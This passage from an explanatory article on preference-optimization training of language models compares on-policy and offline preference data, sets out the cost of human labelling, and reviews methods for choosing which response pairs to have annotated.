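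A developer can also keep an earlier checkpoint. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trains a model to put another model's internal activations into words, ran up to six rounds of DPO and selected a checkpoint by validation performance instead of taking the one from the last round. Selecting a checkpoint this way only works if the validation measure doesn't share the training judge's errors.

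### The cost of asking people

Human labels would avoid some of a fixed judge's errors, but they are slow and expensive to collect every round. Liu and colleagues, who built Skywork-Reward-V2, estimate that each human-labelled pair cost them 10 to 70 cents and took 10 seconds to 5 minutes. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 320,000 preference queries for its own method and 600,000 for a competing one. At those prices, 320,000 human labels would cost $32,000 to $224,000. At one minute per label, 20 annotators would need almost seven 40-hour weeks, and training would have to pause each round while they worked.

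Choosing pairs carefully might reduce the number of labels needed, but Oh and colleagues found little benefit during online training. They compared random pairs with a method that picks prompts on which the policy is uncertain, then picks response pairs with a large implied reward gap. The method didn't consistently improve win rates, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some collapses in Gemma-2B, the most fragile model. They tested only one selection rule, so others may do better.

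### When a fixed dataset does as well

On-policy data have little advantage when the fixed data already cover the ideal policy well. In the bounds of Kim, Yun and colleagues, the offline total, C/e², is no larger than the on-policy term, R²/e², if C is at most R². The offline lower bound applies to responses from π₀, and responses from another source have their own coverage coefficient, which can be much smaller.

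Other models' responses can even be better to train on than the policy's own. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice...?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models for one round on either UltraFeedback's existing responses or the model's own. The same preference model labelled both sets. The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Before training | Existing responses | Own responses |
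| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

A weak model rarely writes a good response, so comparing its own responses provides little information about what a good one looks like. But after Zephyr had trained for one round on existing responses, a second round on its own responses raised its win rate to 33.3%, compared with 23.8% for a second round on existing responses. Sun and colleagues conclude that models need diverse responses first and high-quality ones later. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which the developer generates only one batch of on-policy pairs, before training, and mixes it with existing data.

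If people can label only one batch, the developer can still choose what goes into it. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, generate many responses per prompt, since responses are inexpensive to generate, and send only the most informative pairs to annotators. They prove matching upper and lower bounds in which the choice of pairs matters only through how precisely the labels determine the policy's parameters in the directions that affect its final performance. Their selection rules needed fewer labels than common alternatives on film reviews and Anthropic's chat data. But all the responses come from the reference policy, so the method can't collect labels for a good response that this policy never generates.
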